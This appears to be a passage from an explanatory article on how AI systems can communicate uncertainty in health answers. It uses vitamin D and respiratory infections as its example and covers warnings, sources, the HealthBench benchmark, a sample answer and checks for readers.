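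For contested questions, impersonal wording such as "the evidence is uncertain" is often more accurate than "I'm not sure." A system may report with high confidence that the trials of vitamin D leave room for either a small benefit or none. Saying "I'm not sure" would wrongly suggest that a better system could answer the question.

Warnings can also make people ignore correct answers. Suppose a system is right 80 times in 100 and adds the same warning to every answer. If the warning leads people to reject 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, they avoid 6 mistakes but lose 8 correct answers. Warning only about doubtful answers would be better, but the system would need a way to identify them.

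Visible sources can also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues reported an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources.

Sources do little to help readers spot a one-sided answer, though. A range such as "57 to 60 people in 100" would help more, because it shows how small the benefit may be and how uncertain it is.

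### What a health benchmark rewards

Developers tend to improve what their tests measure, so it matters whether those tests reward honest uncertainty. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote criteria for judging the replies, and each criterion adds or subtracts points. One theme of the benchmark is how models respond under uncertainty.

This suits contested questions better than a yes-or-no answer key, because doctors can award points for describing weak evidence as weak and deduct them for false confidence. But Jung and colleagues point out in a comparison of benchmarks that HealthBench doesn't require models to search the open web. A model could score well on it and still write a careful, hedged answer based on the 2021 vitamin D analysis.

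### A model answer about vitamin D

A good answer to "Does vitamin D prevent colds?" could read:

> Vitamin D probably doesn't lower the risk of respiratory infections by much, if at all. A 2025 analysis pooled 40 trials with about 62,000 people. If 60 in 100 people would normally have a respiratory infection during a trial, about 58 or 59 would with vitamin D, with a plausible range of 57 to 60. The researchers rated the certainty as moderate. They counted everything from colds to pneumonia, so the effect on colds alone is less clear. Children and people taking small daily doses seemed to benefit more, but that could be chance. The largest recent trial enrolled older Americans, most of whom already had enough vitamin D. Some experts argue that such trials can miss a benefit in people who lack it. The trials found no increase in serious side effects.

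The table compares it with the standard for a good answer.

| A good answer gives | In this answer |
|---|---|
| Direction and size | Little or no benefit: 58 or 59 people ill instead of 60, with a range |
| Certainty | Moderate for respiratory infections, less clear for colds alone |
| Date | 2025 |
| Whom it applies to | Best evidence for older adults with enough vitamin D; possible differences for children and small daily doses |
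| Who disagrees | Experts who think the trials may miss a benefit, with their reason |

The first sentence is short enough to remember and accurate on its own. The answer leaves the choice to the reader. Its main weakness is that it doesn't name the experts or give the end date of the search for trials, though links could supply both.

Few AI answers will look like this, but a reader can make some quick checks:

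- Ask how many people in 100 would benefit, and what the plausible range is.
- Ask for the latest systematic review of the same question. Open it, compare its main result with the answer, and see when its search for studies ended.
- Check whether the linked pages describe different studies or the same one.
- See who runs those pages and whether they sell the treatment.
- Compare the people and doses in the studies with your own situation.
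- Start a new conversation and turn the question round, for example "Is vitamin D useless against colds?" If the conclusion changes, don't rely on either answer.

Two answers that agree can still leave out the same evidence, so opening the review is the most useful of these checks. Its abstract is usually free and takes a couple of minutes to read.
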